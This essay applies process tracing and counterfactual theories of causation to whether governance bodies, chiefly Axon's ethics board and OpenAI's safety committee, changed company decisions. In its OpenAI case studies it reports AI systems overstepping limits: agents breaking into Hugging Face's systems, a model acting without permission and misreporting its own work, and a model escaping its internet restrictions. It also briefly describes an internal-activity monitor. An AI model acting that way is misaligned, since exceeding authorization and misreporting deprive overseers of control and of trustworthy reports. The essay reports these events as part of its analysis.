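Passing several weak tests can also strengthen a claim. Mahoney points out that a false claim might pass one straw-in-the-wind test by luck but is unlikely to pass many. This works only if the tests rely on independent evidence. Ten news stories about the Indian test that all rely on the same New Yorker article count as one piece of evidence.

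### From knowing to causing

A body that knew about a choice in time and objected to it could have changed it. Mahoney recommends showing that it did by testing the claim at a step between the cause and the outcome, because events close together are easier to connect.

The claim that a safety committee's letter delayed a launch passes a smoking-gun test if the launch could not have slipped unless a particular manager took it off the calendar, and she would not have done so without the letter. Together, these conditions mean that the launch would not have slipped without the letter. Mahoney finds the same reasoning in Barrington Moore's history of English democracy. Moore held that parliamentary democracy could not have developed while a traditional peasantry survived, and that the enclosure of common land was essential to removing that peasantry, so enclosure was necessary for democracy.

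The hoop version starts from a step that was enough by itself to cause the delay. If the delay depended on the letter, that step must have depended on it too. Suppose a safeguard failed its tests a week before the committee wrote, and the company's rules forbade a release until engineers had fixed it. That failure was enough to delay the launch and did not depend on the letter. The launch would therefore have slipped without the letter, so the claim that the letter was necessary is false.

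Showing that the launch would have gone ahead if the manager had ignored the letter does not establish the second link in the smoking-gun version, because if no letter had been sent, another group might have raised the same objection.

### A smoking gun that is missing: Axon in 2022

Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had an ethics board of outside experts who advised it on new technology but could not block anything. In spring 2022 the company asked the board about a limited trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers, and the board voted eight to four against it. Board members pleaded with the company to hold back, but on June 2, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much broader plan to develop Taser drones as a defense against mass shootings, including in schools.

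The plan drew heavy public criticism. On Sunday, June 5, Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, announced that the company was pausing the work. In the same announcement, he expressed regret that some members had chosen to withdraw from the ethics board, so he already knew they were leaving. Nine members published their resignation the next day.

The board plainly failed to stop the announcement, so its advice was ignored there. The pause is harder to explain. The main rival to the claim that the board caused it is that Smith backed down because of public outcry, and most of the evidence fits both explanations equally well.

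| Evidence | Does it favor the board over the outcry? |
|---|---|
| The board voted against a smaller trial, and members pleaded with Axon before the announcement | No. Smith knew about both on June 2 and went ahead |
| The pause came three days after the announcement | No. Outsiders were criticizing the plan during the same three days |
| Smith attributed the pause to feedback | No. The word covers the board's members and everyone else |
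| Axon paused to consult more people and did not promise to abandon the idea | No. This would placate critics of either kind |
| Smith knew before the pause that members were leaving | Slightly. The pause could not have been a response to their resignations otherwise |

The board's admirers are most likely to cite its vote, which is probably the weakest evidence about the pause. Smith had already overridden the vote, and it was weeks old when he changed his mind between Thursday and Sunday. Something new presumably changed his mind, and that could have been either the resignations or the criticism from everyone else, since both were new.

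A smoking gun would have to show that the resignations, rather than the press coverage, caused the pause. For example, Smith might have written to a colleague on Saturday that Axon would go ahead despite the bad press, then written again after hearing about the resignations to say that the company had to stop. The press coverage would have been much the same both times, so the resignations would be the most likely reason for the change. No such exchange is public. Its absence is only weak evidence against the board's influence, because executives rarely explain themselves so clearly, and the resignations could have caused the pause without leaving such a record.

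It seems likely that the resignations contributed to the pause, and much less likely that the vote did. This matters for anyone using Axon as a model for AI developers, because any group of respected advisers can resign, whether or not a charter gives them formal powers, but they can do so only once.

### A test depends on the rival

The resignations also helped to cause the outcry, because members criticized the plan in public and reporters quoted them. The two explanations are therefore not fully separate. Collier (2011), in *Teaching Process Tracing*, credits Sherry Zaks with showing that the force of a test depends on how a claim relates to its rival. If the two are mutually exclusive, evidence for one is evidence against the other. If they are coincident, each works independently toward the same result, and confirming one does not weaken the other. If they are congruent, they interact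 to produce the result, and a test does much less to eliminate the rival. The two explanations in the Axon case look congruent. Proof that the outcry worried Smith would not show that the board's members were irrelevant, because they had helped to cause it.

The same piece of evidence can also provide a different test depending on the rival explanation. Suppose a launch date moved the day after a committee's letter. If the rival explanation is that management had already decided to wait, the timing is quite distinctive, because the date would already have moved. If the rival is that alarming test results reached management and the committee at the same time, the timing is weak evidence, because the date would have moved that week anyway. An investigator who calls something a smoking gun should therefore say which rival it rules out.

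Ingo Rohlfing (2014), in *Comparative Hypothesis Testing via Process Tracing*, objects to the usual account of doubly decisive tests for a related reason. He argues that it confuses evidence that only one explanation predicts with evidence on which two explanations make contradictory predictions. Suppose a manager tells engineers to run the extra tests that the committee wants. Only the explanation that credits the committee predicts this message. But the message does not refute the rival explanation, because management might already have postponed the launch for lack of computing capacity and used the spare weeks to satisfy the committee. A log of changes to the launch calendar, however, will be inconsistent with one of the explanations, because one implies that the date moved after the letter and the other implies that it moved before.

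Even the log would not be decisive against every rival explanation, because it cannot rule out that the alarming test results, which reached everyone at once, caused the decision. Mahoney notes that a doubly decisive test is a separate test of each explanation, each with its own generalization, even when all of them use the same evidence. Collier reports Andrew Bennett's view that single tests of this kind are rare in social science, but that researchers can sometimes get the same result by combining several. For a delayed release, the calendar log might rule out the claim that management had already decided, and the dates of the test results might rule out the claim that the results alone caused the delay. Dowding's example of doubly decisive evidence is cabinet minutes, which show what a government thought it was doing and sometimes why. A safety committee's minutes might do the same, but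 they would record management's reasons only as management chose to present them.

### Dowding's doubts

Dowding, a political scientist, thinks researchers have claimed too much for process tracing. His main objection is that a single case cannot test a general theory. He says Arthur Eddington's observations during a solar eclipse persuaded only people who already accepted Einstein's theory of relativity. A case study can show whether a mechanism operated in that case, but a failure there does not prove the mechanism false elsewhere.

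This means that neither the Axon case nor the ChatGPT case shows whether boards in general restrain technology companies. But we can still ask whether the SSC delayed a particular release. Dowding accepts that process tracing can reveal which of several mechanisms operated in a given case, and that it can explain single events better than large statistical studies do. Supporters generalize too far if they conclude from one well-documented delay that safety committees work, as do critics who conclude from one bypassed review that the committees are only for show.

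He also complains that real research seldom fits the four tests neatly. Even Bennett, one of the method's leading advocates, left readers to work out how his historical evidence matched them. The complaint is fair, and the Axon evidence illustrates it, since most of it is straw-in-the-wind evidence. The tests still help to check an argument. A supporter of the claim who has to say whether the eight-to-four vote was a hoop or a smoking gun will notice that Smith overrode it, and a reader who disagrees with the label can say which assumption is wrong. Dowding similarly regards talk of probability in process tracing as a metaphor unless researchers measure something, an objection that belongs in the discussion of the arithmetic.

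His point about stability is useful to investigators because he argues that a cause matters more if the outcome would still have depended on it in slightly different circumstances. For example, a committee's letter might delay a launch only because the chief executive was traveling and a cautious deputy opened it. The letter caused the delay, but if the chief executive would have thrown it away, the case is weak evidence of how the company will treat the next letter.

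Dowding's hardest objection to answer is what he calls "the honest detective's problem". Once the police have a prime suspect, it is efficient for them to look for evidence against that person, which makes them less likely to find evidence against anyone else. Someone investigating whether a committee delayed a release will request the committee's letters and interview its members, but may never ask the engineers whether a computing shortage caused the delay. Dowding thinks examining rival explanations helps, but warns that investigators may still favor whichever one starts to look strongest.

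Mahoney is more accepting of tests that investigators build around evidence they found by chance, and he compares investigators to detectives too. But he acknowledges that many people consider a test stronger if the researcher designed it before seeing the evidence. For a disputed release, investigators could write down what each explanation predicts before they open the files, and spend as much time looking for a computing shortage as for the letter.

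## Telling an intervention from a decision management had already made

Critics of safety committees usually suspect that management had already decided and the committee agreed afterwards. Testing this rival explanation requires a date for the decision, which companies rarely record. The relevant date is the point of commitment, after which management could change course only by reversing itself. A governance body can shape the choice until then, but afterwards it can only get management to undo something, which tends to leave traces such as cancelled bookings and difficult calls to customers.

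### Finding the point of commitment

Suppose a chief executive tells colleagues in March that a model should come out in June. In April, someone enters June 1 in the launch calendar. On May 4 the head of product is still asking the engineers whether June 1 or June 15 would suit them better, and on May 11 the company tells a cloud provider to expect the model on June 1. The remark in March was only a preference, and the calendar entry could have been moved in April without affecting anyone. After May 11, changing the date would have meant telling the provider that the plan had changed. The company therefore committed to June 1 between May 4 and May 11.

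Investigators can usually get no more than an interval like this from the documents. A committee that objected on May 1 could still have influenced the launch date, while one that first heard of the launch on May 15 could not. If the committee objected on May 7, investigators can't tell from the documents whether it was in time, and they should say so rather than pick a convenient day.

For each document, it helps to ask how disruptive it would have been to reverse the decision at the time, and who would have needed to hear about the change. Launch calendars are the obvious place to start. A single entry means little, because teams often enter a date just to reserve a slot. The history of changes is more useful, since a date that had already moved three times was never much of a commitment.

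Notices to partners are better evidence, because a company that abandons a plan it has announced to a partner faces embarrassment or a contractual penalty. The partner also has a copy of the notice that the company cannot edit. Microsoft resells OpenAI's models and presumably needs some warning before a launch, so its files might provide independent dates for OpenAI's decisions.

Budgets are harder to interpret. A company that books computing capacity for the first week of June has committed itself to launching something, but it could use the same capacity for a different model. Draft announcements can mislead too, because communications staff write some of them for outcomes that never happen. Unless a draft was approved, it shows only that management was considering a course of action, not that it had chosen one.

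Instructions to staff are probably the best evidence, because people act on them. If management decided to pause training, the computing cluster's logs will record when the runs stopped, whatever anyone remembers later.

A single release involves several decisions, and management commits to them at different times. It may fix the date in May but leave open until the last evening which customers get the model first. A committee that speaks up in the final week is then too late to change the date, but it can still affect who gets access first.

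Management can also commit itself to a delay without deciding to delay. If the final safety tests take two weeks and nobody has started them ten days before the launch, the company cannot launch on time unless it skips the tests. A committee that asks for a postponement a week before the launch will then appear to have caused the delay.

### Why the announcement date is a poor guide

Outsiders often know only the date of the announcement, so they tend to treat it as the date of the decision. But the announcement usually comes last, and companies time it for their own reasons, such as a conference or an interview with a reporter. Dating the decision by the announcement makes governance bodies look more influential than they are. Suppose management decided on July 10 to delay a launch, a committee wrote on July 20 to ask for a delay, and the company announced the delay on July 30. Outsiders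 who date the decision to July 30 would think the committee's letter came before it, when the letter came ten days after.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a pause in training at least two weeks after it began. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a post dated August 18, described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for OpenAI's latest models intended for release. OpenAI wrote about the pause in the past tense and had already resumed smaller training runs. A two-week pause that was over by August 18 must have begun by August 4, so a committee letter dated August 10 would have come before the announcement but at least six days after the pause began.

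OpenAI's announcement of August 7 also came after some of the events it described. The company had reached its conclusion about Astra's cyber capabilities only the night before. But according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), members of its technical staff had told a security conference earlier that week that it was slowing down testing while it improved its security. One of them, Michael Dalton, called this "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". A White House official also told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration that it planned to delay the release. If the government already knew about the delay, OpenAI could not have dropped it without visibly reversing itself. The official didn't date the conversation, and asking for a date would be an easy way to narrow the interval.

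Occasionally, announcing a plan is what commits management to it. Axon's chief executive could have dropped the company's Taser drone plan with little embarrassment before it was announced in June 2022, but three days after the announcement he had to retreat in public.

### What the details of a decision reveal

Dates can rule out a claim, but they rarely prove one, because a committee may learn of a launch and object in time yet still make no difference. *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case* (Wang, 2026) addresses this difficulty, starting with the philosopher Runhardt's criticism of a study of the Second Chechen War. The study showed that foreign fighters arrived, that schools and training camps followed, and that insurgents then adopted radical tactics such as suicide bombing. Runhardt objected that this established the order of events but not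 what would have happened without the camps. She recommended comparing the war with similar wars that foreign fighters had not joined.

Wang doubts that researchers can often find cases similar enough to compare. OpenAI's slowdown has almost no comparable cases, since Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns. Wang recommends looking more closely at the outcome itself, because different causes can produce the same kind of event but tend to differ in the details. If a suspected cause was at work, and certain background assumptions hold, the event should have particular features that it would otherwise lack.

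The idea comes largely from the philosopher David Lewis, who thought that a cause normally affects how and when something happens as well as whether it happens. If Billy throws a rock at a bottle a little earlier, the bottle breaks a little earlier, and if he throws it harder, the bottle shatters differently. Similarly, if a committee caused a two-week delay by asking for two weeks of testing, asking for four weeks should have produced a longer delay. If the delay would have lasted two weeks either way, something else probably set its length.

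Wang's main example is sociologist Vesla Weaver's study of the harsh American crime laws of the late 1960s. Weaver argued that conservative politicians who had lost the fight over civil rights took up crime as a way to regain control over racial policy. Two rival explanations were rising crime and voters' resentment of the civil rights movement. Weaver looked at the laws' contents and found that many targeted riots, although crime was rising fastest in rural areas and mostly in property offenses. An amendment to the Safe Streets Act of 1968 sent federal grants to the states instead of directly to cities, which was too technical a change for angry voters to have demanded.

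The timing also favored her explanation. Crime had been rising for nearly a decade before it became a major political issue, and the public took little interest in it until 1966, after conservatives had begun campaigning on it and getting laws passed. Finally, the politicians behind these laws were largely the ones who had opposed civil rights legislation.

Suppose a release is delayed, a committee asks for outside biologists to repeat one particular test with the model's filters switched off, and the new launch plan includes that test. If management had already decided to wait for more computing capacity, that decision gave it no reason to add the test, so its inclusion suggests that the committee influenced the plan. A request for "more testing" would be much weaker evidence, because almost anyone worried about a model asks for more testing.

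These inferences are only as reliable as their background assumptions. Weaver had to assume that ordinary voters neither knew nor cared how Washington distributed its grants. For a safety committee, the doubtful assumption is that it came up with its demands itself. If an engineer had already proposed the biologists' test in a briefing, its appearance in the committee's letter does not show that management needed the committee to suggest it. An investigator therefore has to trace the wording back through the briefing papers. Wang calls his approach a partial solution and leaves room for other kinds of evidence within a case.

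### Ten pieces of evidence

The tests below are for the claim that a governance body changed a decision, against the rival explanation that management had already decided.

| Evidence | Test | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The body learned of the choice before the point of commitment | Hoop | If it did not, it cannot have shaped the choice, though it may have forced a reversal later. Passing means little where managers brief the body routinely |
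| Management's plan just before the body acted differed from what it finally did | Hoop | If the two are the same, nothing changed. If they differ, something changed the plan, but perhaps not the body |
| The body objected before management changed the plan | Hoop | If the plan changed first, the objection did not change it, though management may have expected one |
| The final decision contains specific terms that the body proposed first | Smoking gun | Management is unlikely to have arrived at the same terms alone. The inference fails if staff had already suggested them |
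| A dated message from management names the body's demand as the reason | Smoking gun | Strongest if the message is private and older than the announcement |
| A written recommendation to launch, a written refusal and a moved date, with no new information in between | Nearly doubly decisive | Management wanted to launch until the body refused |
| Staff kept preparing for the old date until the body objected | Straw in the wind | Fits the claim, but managers may have decided to wait without telling their staff |
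| Minutes record that the body "discussed" the matter | Straw in the wind | Bodies discuss the plans they approve as well as those they change |
| The company's announcement credits the body | Straw in the wind | The company gains from looking well supervised in either case |
| A draft announcing the new plan is older than the body's objection | Smoking gun for the rival | Management had chosen the change alone, unless it was preparing drafts for several outcomes |

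A recommendation, a refusal and a moved date are strong evidence together because each document fills a gap that the others leave. Suppose managers write on May 20 to recommend a launch on June 1. The committee refuses in writing on May 22, and on May 23 the launch moves to June 15. The recommendation shows that managers had not decided to wait three days before the date moved. The refusal shows that the committee acted, and the calendar shows a response to the refusal.

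Something else could still have prompted the change between May 20 and May 23, such as a failed test, a competitor's launch of a similar model, or a call from a government official. Ruling these out means checking the test results, security alerts and telephone records for the whole period, which is manageable for three days but not for three months. The gap between the recommendation and the change of date should therefore be as short as possible.

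Even this combination is not quite decisive. The managers who recommend a launch may not be the ones who decide on it. At OpenAI, for example, the chief executive might already have privately decided to wait when the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation arrived. A manager might also recommend a launch while expecting a refusal, so that the committee takes the blame for disappointing the sales team. Conversely, a committee can stop a launch by phone, so the absence of a written refusal is strong evidence against an intervention only in a company that puts refusals in writing.

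A message that names the committee's demand as the reason for a decision is more convincing the less its author had to gain by writing it. A manager who tells a colleague, "Move it, the committee won't sign off," is probably telling the truth, because the colleague needs to know why the schedule changed. The same reason in a press release would be much weaker evidence. But a manager could also blame the committee in private to avoid admitting that his own team was late, so it helps to check whether the team was ready.

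When a body acts after management has committed to a decision, and management then changes course, the hoop test for timing applies separately to the original decision and to the change. Suppose a committee first hears of a launch after the company has notified its partners. The committee objects, and the company withdraws the notices. The claim that the committee influenced the original decision to launch fails the hoop test. But the withdrawal is a new decision with its own point of commitment, and the claim that the committee influenced it may pass every test.

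### The Astra slowdown of August 2026

OpenAI's slowdown in the summer of 2026 consisted of several decisions made on different dates. Immediately after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI stopped its research clusters from running frontier models wherever the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to execute code, then checked each kind of work separately. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning had begun by August 4. On August 7 the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. It also delayed parts of Astra's release, which did not take place until September.

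It is therefore better to ask whether the SSC caused each step of the slowdown than whether it caused the slowdown as a whole. The first step was an emergency measure, which management probably took before any committee could meet. The later steps left directors more time to say something.

The committee passes the hoop test of knowing in time for at least part of this. In a post about the incident dated July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was imposing strict controls on its research infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity" and regularly briefing the SSC on the controls and their impact. Three days later, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), a spokesperson said that the committee had oversight of the review. So the committee knew by July 21 that research had slowed, and could have asked for more before August 4. OpenAI has not disclosed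 when in July or early August the pause began, so it is unclear whether the committee asked before then.

Nothing comparable is public about August 7. OpenAI reached its conclusion the night before the announcement, based on tests from "the past few days" and expert assessments. If the committee heard about Astra only the next morning, it was too late to influence the decision to pause work on the model, but perhaps early enough to influence the release, which was still weeks away.

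For the claim to hold, the plan must also have changed. The White House official spoke of plans to delay the release, but Axios noted that the release date had been unclear, so nobody outside OpenAI can work out how long the delay was. In the earlier sentence with slots, Y is the September 3 release and X is blank.

Most of the kinds of feature Wang describes suggest that staff designed the safeguards. For example, OpenAI described a system in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity for every token (roughly a word) it generates. The system passes suspicious cases to automated investigators, and the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It estimated that the system needs roughly a fifth of the computing power used to run the models it monitors. A part-time committee is unlikely to have specified this, just as angry voters are unlikely to have specified the grant formula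 of 1968. The only person quoted in public about the slowdown before August 7 was also a member of the technical staff.

But these details concern the safeguards, and a committee can order a pause without designing any. If the SSC told management to stop the large training run until its environment was safe, the engineers would still have worked out the details. The restart may be better evidence of the committee's influence than the pause. OpenAI restarted the run on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, and it has not said who judged that the company had met them. If the engineers had been ready for a week and the committee approved the restart at a meeting on August 27, its approval probably mattered. If the run resumed as soon as the engineers finished, any approval by the committee looks more like ratification.

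Management also had reasons to slow down without any pressure from directors. Fortune reported that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had committed it to pausing development once a model reached the Critical threshold. That commitment can explain the pause of August 7 but probably not the earlier pause in reinforcement learning, because that began at least two days before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. Earlier test results or the Hugging Face incident might have been enough to prompt the earlier pause. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although it also said that the incident had underscored the urgency. On September 1, it described the two-week pause as coming "after" the incident.

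The expense of the slowdown shows that someone had a strong reason to slow down, but not whether that reason reached management through the SSC. Supporters of the committee might point out that OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", which a company would not normally choose for itself. But after its own agents had attacked another company, OpenAI also faced serious harm if it carried on as before.

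### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the model released earlier that month. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI "has chosen" not to release it. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the new model sometimes went ahead with a project without asking permission, and did not always accurately report what it had and had not done. It had improved in other ways, such as being less likely than earlier models to give up when a task became difficult, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

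The earlier plan is clearer here than for GPT-6 Astra. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of the Journal's report, puts the planned launch within days or weeks, with October as the target. The claim that a body changed the decision therefore passes the hoop test requiring that the plan changed. A launch that close would normally have involved notifying partners and reserving computing capacity, so OpenAI may already have committed to it and had to reverse itself.

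The story appeared the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where the company has presented new models before. If GPT-6.1 Astra was on the program, the day someone removed it would be a much better date for the decision than September 28, and the relevant question would be what the SSC's members knew on that day.

Jain's reasons are specific, which ought to help, but management may have shared them. She compared how well the new model and GPT-6 Astra stayed within the limits that users had authorized, which OpenAI had presented as one of GPT-6 Astra's strengths when it released that model on September 3. Releasing a successor that did worse would have undermined the company's claim. OpenAI also described a procedure in which tests of a model's alignment, meaning whether it does what people intend, can block its internal use. Staff were evidently used to holding models back on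 these grounds, so it is quite plausible that Jain's team found the problem and management agreed.

It does not count much against the committee, though. The SSC learns about a model largely from the tests that Jain's team runs, so if the committee had refused, it would probably have cited the same results in much the same words. Wang's method needs features that differ between the explanations, and these reasons would be the same under both. A more useful detail would be a condition that the safety team had not asked for, such as an independent test before any later version is released.

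On September 20 an OpenAI research model got around its internet restrictions during training. Mint reported that it was a different model from the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI disclosed on September 25 that it had responded by stopping training, evaluation and some uses of its most capable models. If GPT-6.1 Astra was among them, the October launch may have been at risk before anyone formally cancelled it.

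A commercial motive is less convincing. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and that scrapping a model just before the conference would hurt. He expects some people to call the announcement a publicity stunt, but sees signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems. These costs make it more likely that worry about the model was sincere, but they don't show whether the decision came from Jain's worry, the chief executive's or the committee's.

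When Jackson calls the choice OpenAI's "seemingly unilateral decision", he is contrasting the company with a government regulator. His article does not discuss who decided inside OpenAI, so the phrase would not help critics of the SSC show that management acted alone. He also reports that OpenAI will build future versions of GPT-6 on the same underlying model. The shelving is therefore a reversal for GPT-6.1 Astra, but if OpenAI releases a corrected version under another name a few months later, the effect on customers will be closer to a delay with added conditions.

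### Whom the statements name as the decider

The SSC appears in the July statement about the incident and then disappears from the ones about slowing down.

| Statement | Step | Decider | Is the SSC named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 21, with later updates | Strict controls on research | "We" | Yes. It oversees the review and receives briefings on the controls |
| OpenAI, August 7 | Pause of Astra work that fell short of new controls | "We" | No |
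| OpenAI, August 18 | Two-week pause in reinforcement learning, with the largest run still on hold | "We" | No, and neither is any other board or committee |
| OpenAI, September 1 | Delay to parts of Astra's development and release, and restart of the large run | "We" | No |
| Jain's comments, reported on September 28 | Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | The company | No, in the accounts by CBS News, Mint and Reporter.gr |

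Even the July statement describes OpenAI as imposing the controls and briefing the committee on them. On July 28, OpenAI added that it would go over the matter with the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group once its review of the incident was complete. On August 18 it was still promising to publish its findings in the coming weeks, so that session may well have taken place after the two-week pause ended. These details lean toward ratification, but they are only straw-in-the-wind evidence, since a director can use a briefing to press for more.

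The word "we" doesn't show who made the decision. It could refer to the chief executive, the safety staff or the company including its board, and OpenAI would probably have used it whoever decided. A statement that doesn't name the committee is evidence against the committee having forced the pause only if OpenAI would have been likely to name it in that case.

OpenAI mentioned the SSC repeatedly in July, so it has no general policy of leaving the committee out, and it is a little surprising that its long post about pausing research doesn't mention the committee if the committee had demanded the pause. But the July mentions reassured the public that somebody independent was watching. Naming the committee in August as the source of the pause would have suggested that management had needed someone to stop it, while OpenAI was presenting the pause as evidence that it was "pacing model development"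 responsibly.

The SSC's proceedings are also confidential, and the public learned of its two formal requests for delay only from Kolter's testimony in court. The committee can evidently act without the company announcing it, so we would expect the silence in August and September whether or not it intervened. The evidence does not show that it had a role in either case, though it may have had one. What else an investigator can infer from missing records depends on who would have kept them.

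## When another cause would have been enough

On the definition used so far, a governance body has intervened if management would have done something different without its act. This resembles David Hume's eighteenth-century rule that "if the [cause] had not been, the [effect] never had existed" (*An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, quoted in *Models of Causality and Causal Inference*, 2022). The rule fails when something else would have produced the same effect. If a committee and a regulator both want to stop a release, for example, the release would stop even if one of them did not act.

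### Two objections, one cancelled launch

A developer plans to launch a model on June 1. On the morning of May 28, its safety committee refuses to approve the launch and a regulator sends an order forbidding it. Management reads both at noon and cancels. Either one alone would have led it to cancel. This is overdetermination, the presence of two or more causes, each of which would have been enough for the same result. Without the committee's refusal, the launch would still have been cancelled, and the same is true without the order. By Hume's rule, neither of them caused the cancellation, which leaves the cancellation with no cause.

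In a slightly different case, the committee refuses on May 28 and management cancels the launch that afternoon. The regulator has an order ready to send the next day but drops it after hearing of the cancellation. Philosophers call this preemption, because one cause acts before another can. Without the refusal, the regulator would have sent the order on May 29 and the June 1 launch would still not have happened. By Hume's rule, the refusal is again not a cause, even though it stopped the launch and the regulator never sent its order.

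If the committee and the regulator both objected, the company has both documents. If the committee acted first and the regulator never sent an objection, the only sign that it would have may be a draft in the regulator's files. An investigator who reads only the company's papers will then conclude that the launch would have gone ahead without the committee.

Describing the result more precisely would let Hume's rule count the committee as a cause, but the rule would then count too many other things as well. Without the committee, management would have cancelled on May 29 rather than May 28. If a day's difference is enough, so is a minute's, and then the assistant who was slow to type the notice also caused the cancellation. The philosopher David Lewis rejected this fix for much the same reason.

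### Lewis and the chain of events

Lewis gave the counterfactual account its best-known modern form in *Causation* (1973). In his terms, one event depends causally on another if the first would not have occurred without the second. He allowed that an event could cause another without this direct dependence, as long as a chain of events connected them, each depending on the one before.

A chain of dependence can handle some cases of preemption. Suppose the committee tells the regulator about its refusal in the morning, the regulator immediately closes its case, and management cancels the launch in the afternoon. The cancellation depends on the refusal. By the afternoon nobody else was going to stop the launch, so the missed launch depends on the cancellation, which completes the chain from the refusal.

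If the regulator keeps its file open until June 1, the chain of dependence breaks. If management had wavered on any day before the launch, the regulator would have issued its order, so the missed launch doesn't depend on the cancellation or on any later step. Lewis's later idea that causes affect how and when things happen handles this case better, because the details of a delay can be traced to the committee even when some delay was certain.

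In 1973 Lewis set aside cases of overdetermination, where more than one cause would have been enough, because he had no firm opinion about what caused what in them. Anyone asking whether a safety committee matters can't set these cases aside, because dangerous models are the most likely to worry several people at once, and any one of their objections might have been enough to change the decision.

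### Wright's test

Courts have long faced this problem. In the standard example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, and the person who lit one of them argues that the house would have burned anyway. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a test for such cases in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), developing an idea of H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result.

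For the launch that both bodies opposed, one set consists of the committee's refusal, the company's rule that management must obey a refusal, and managers who follow the rules. Together these were enough to stop the launch, but the other two would not have been enough without the refusal, so the refusal is a cause. The regulator's order is also a cause because it belongs to another sufficient set.

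In the preemption story, the regulator's set would have to include an order, and there was no order. For Wright, a set is sufficient only if every step of the process that would bring about the result has taken place. On this account, the regulator's determination to act was not sufficient, even if it guaranteed that there would be no launch. To apply the test, an investigator needs to know which steps took place, and can use process tracing to find out.

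### A worked example

In *Causes and Explanations* (2005), the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl express the same idea in equations. Each variable below is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

- C: the committee refuses approval.
- G: the regulator is ready to order a halt.
- M = C. Management cancels if the committee refuses.
- R = 1 if G = 1 and M = 0. The regulator issues its order only if management has not already cancelled.
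- D = 1 if M = 1 or R = 1. The launch does not happen on June 1.

In the preemption story, C and G are both 1, so M is 1, R is 0 and D is 1. An investigator can change one value, leave the other equations alone, and work out what follows.

| Change | M | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The committee does not refuse (C = 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The committee does not refuse, and R stays at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
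| The regulator is not ready (G = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Under Hume's rule, which uses only the second row, the committee made no difference. Halpern and Pearl let the investigator hold other variables at their actual values while changing the suspected cause. The regulator issued no order, so R can stay at 0, and the launch then goes ahead without the refusal, which makes the refusal a cause. The regulator's readiness is not a cause under this test, because management has already cancelled and D stays at 1 without it.

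When both objections arrive on the same morning, C and R both equal 1, and the equation is D = 1 if C = 1 or R = 1. Holding R at its actual value doesn't make D depend on C, because the order stops the launch by itself. The 2005 definition also let the investigator, within limits, set R to a value it never had, so it counted each objection as a cause. Halpern's 2015 revision allows only actual values, so the two objections together are a cause and each is part of one. I doubt the choice of definition matters much for anyone studying a committee, as long as they don't report "part of a cause" as "no cause".

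The more serious weakness is that the answer depends on the equations. If someone leaves out R and writes that the launch fails whenever the committee refuses or the regulator is ready, the model treats both causes the same way and so represents preemption as overdetermination. Each equation is also a claim about the company. M = C, for example, assumes that management obeys its committee. *Process Tracing with Causal Models*, which applies models of this kind to single cases, includes evidence on intervening steps in the data an investigator can use. Here that would be the date management cancelled the launch and proof that no order went out.

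### Rivals that can both be true

Investigators often conclude that the committee wasn't involved because they find that a regulator was. This inference holds only if the two explanations exclude each other, which Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, calls exceedingly rare in social science. Collier's 2019 note to his article lists the four relations between explanations that Zaks distinguishes. Three of them came up in the Axon case. The fourth, "inclusive", most naturally describes a pair in which one explanation contains the other.

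| Relation | Example | What evidence for one explanation does to the other |
|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive | Management cancelled before the committee met, or cancelled because the committee refused | Counts against it |
| Coincident | The committee and the regulator object on the same morning without knowing of each other | Leaves it where it was |
| Congruent | Management would have resisted either objection alone but gives way to the two together | Does not rule it out, and the result needs both |
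| Inclusive | The regulator's questions lead the committee to refuse | May support it, because the refusal is a step in the regulator's influence |

An analyst has to settle how the rival explanations relate to each other before interpreting the evidence. Zaks reexamined a well-known study of the Fashoda crisis, the 1898 standoff between Britain and France over the Upper Nile, and found that the same evidence could yield new and sometimes contradictory conclusions once she allowed for different kinds of rival explanations.

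Some methods still treat explanations as if only one could be right. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) offers a statistical model for weighing evidence that compares an explanation with one rival at a time, and acknowledges as a limitation that theories are often not mutually exclusive. In *Process-Tracing Research Designs*, Ricks and Liu (2018) advise researchers whose rival explanations all survive to judge which one explains the outcome best, as a prosecutor would before a trial. That is reasonable when there was one cause, but if two bodies stopped a launch, an investigator who follows this advice has to credit only one of them.

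### Why OpenAI's nonprofit kept control

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control of the business after the business became a public benefit corporation. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the nonprofit would not have controlled the new corporation under the original plan. Fortune (2025) wrote that calling the move an about-face was an understatement, since OpenAI had pursued the restructuring for more than a year.

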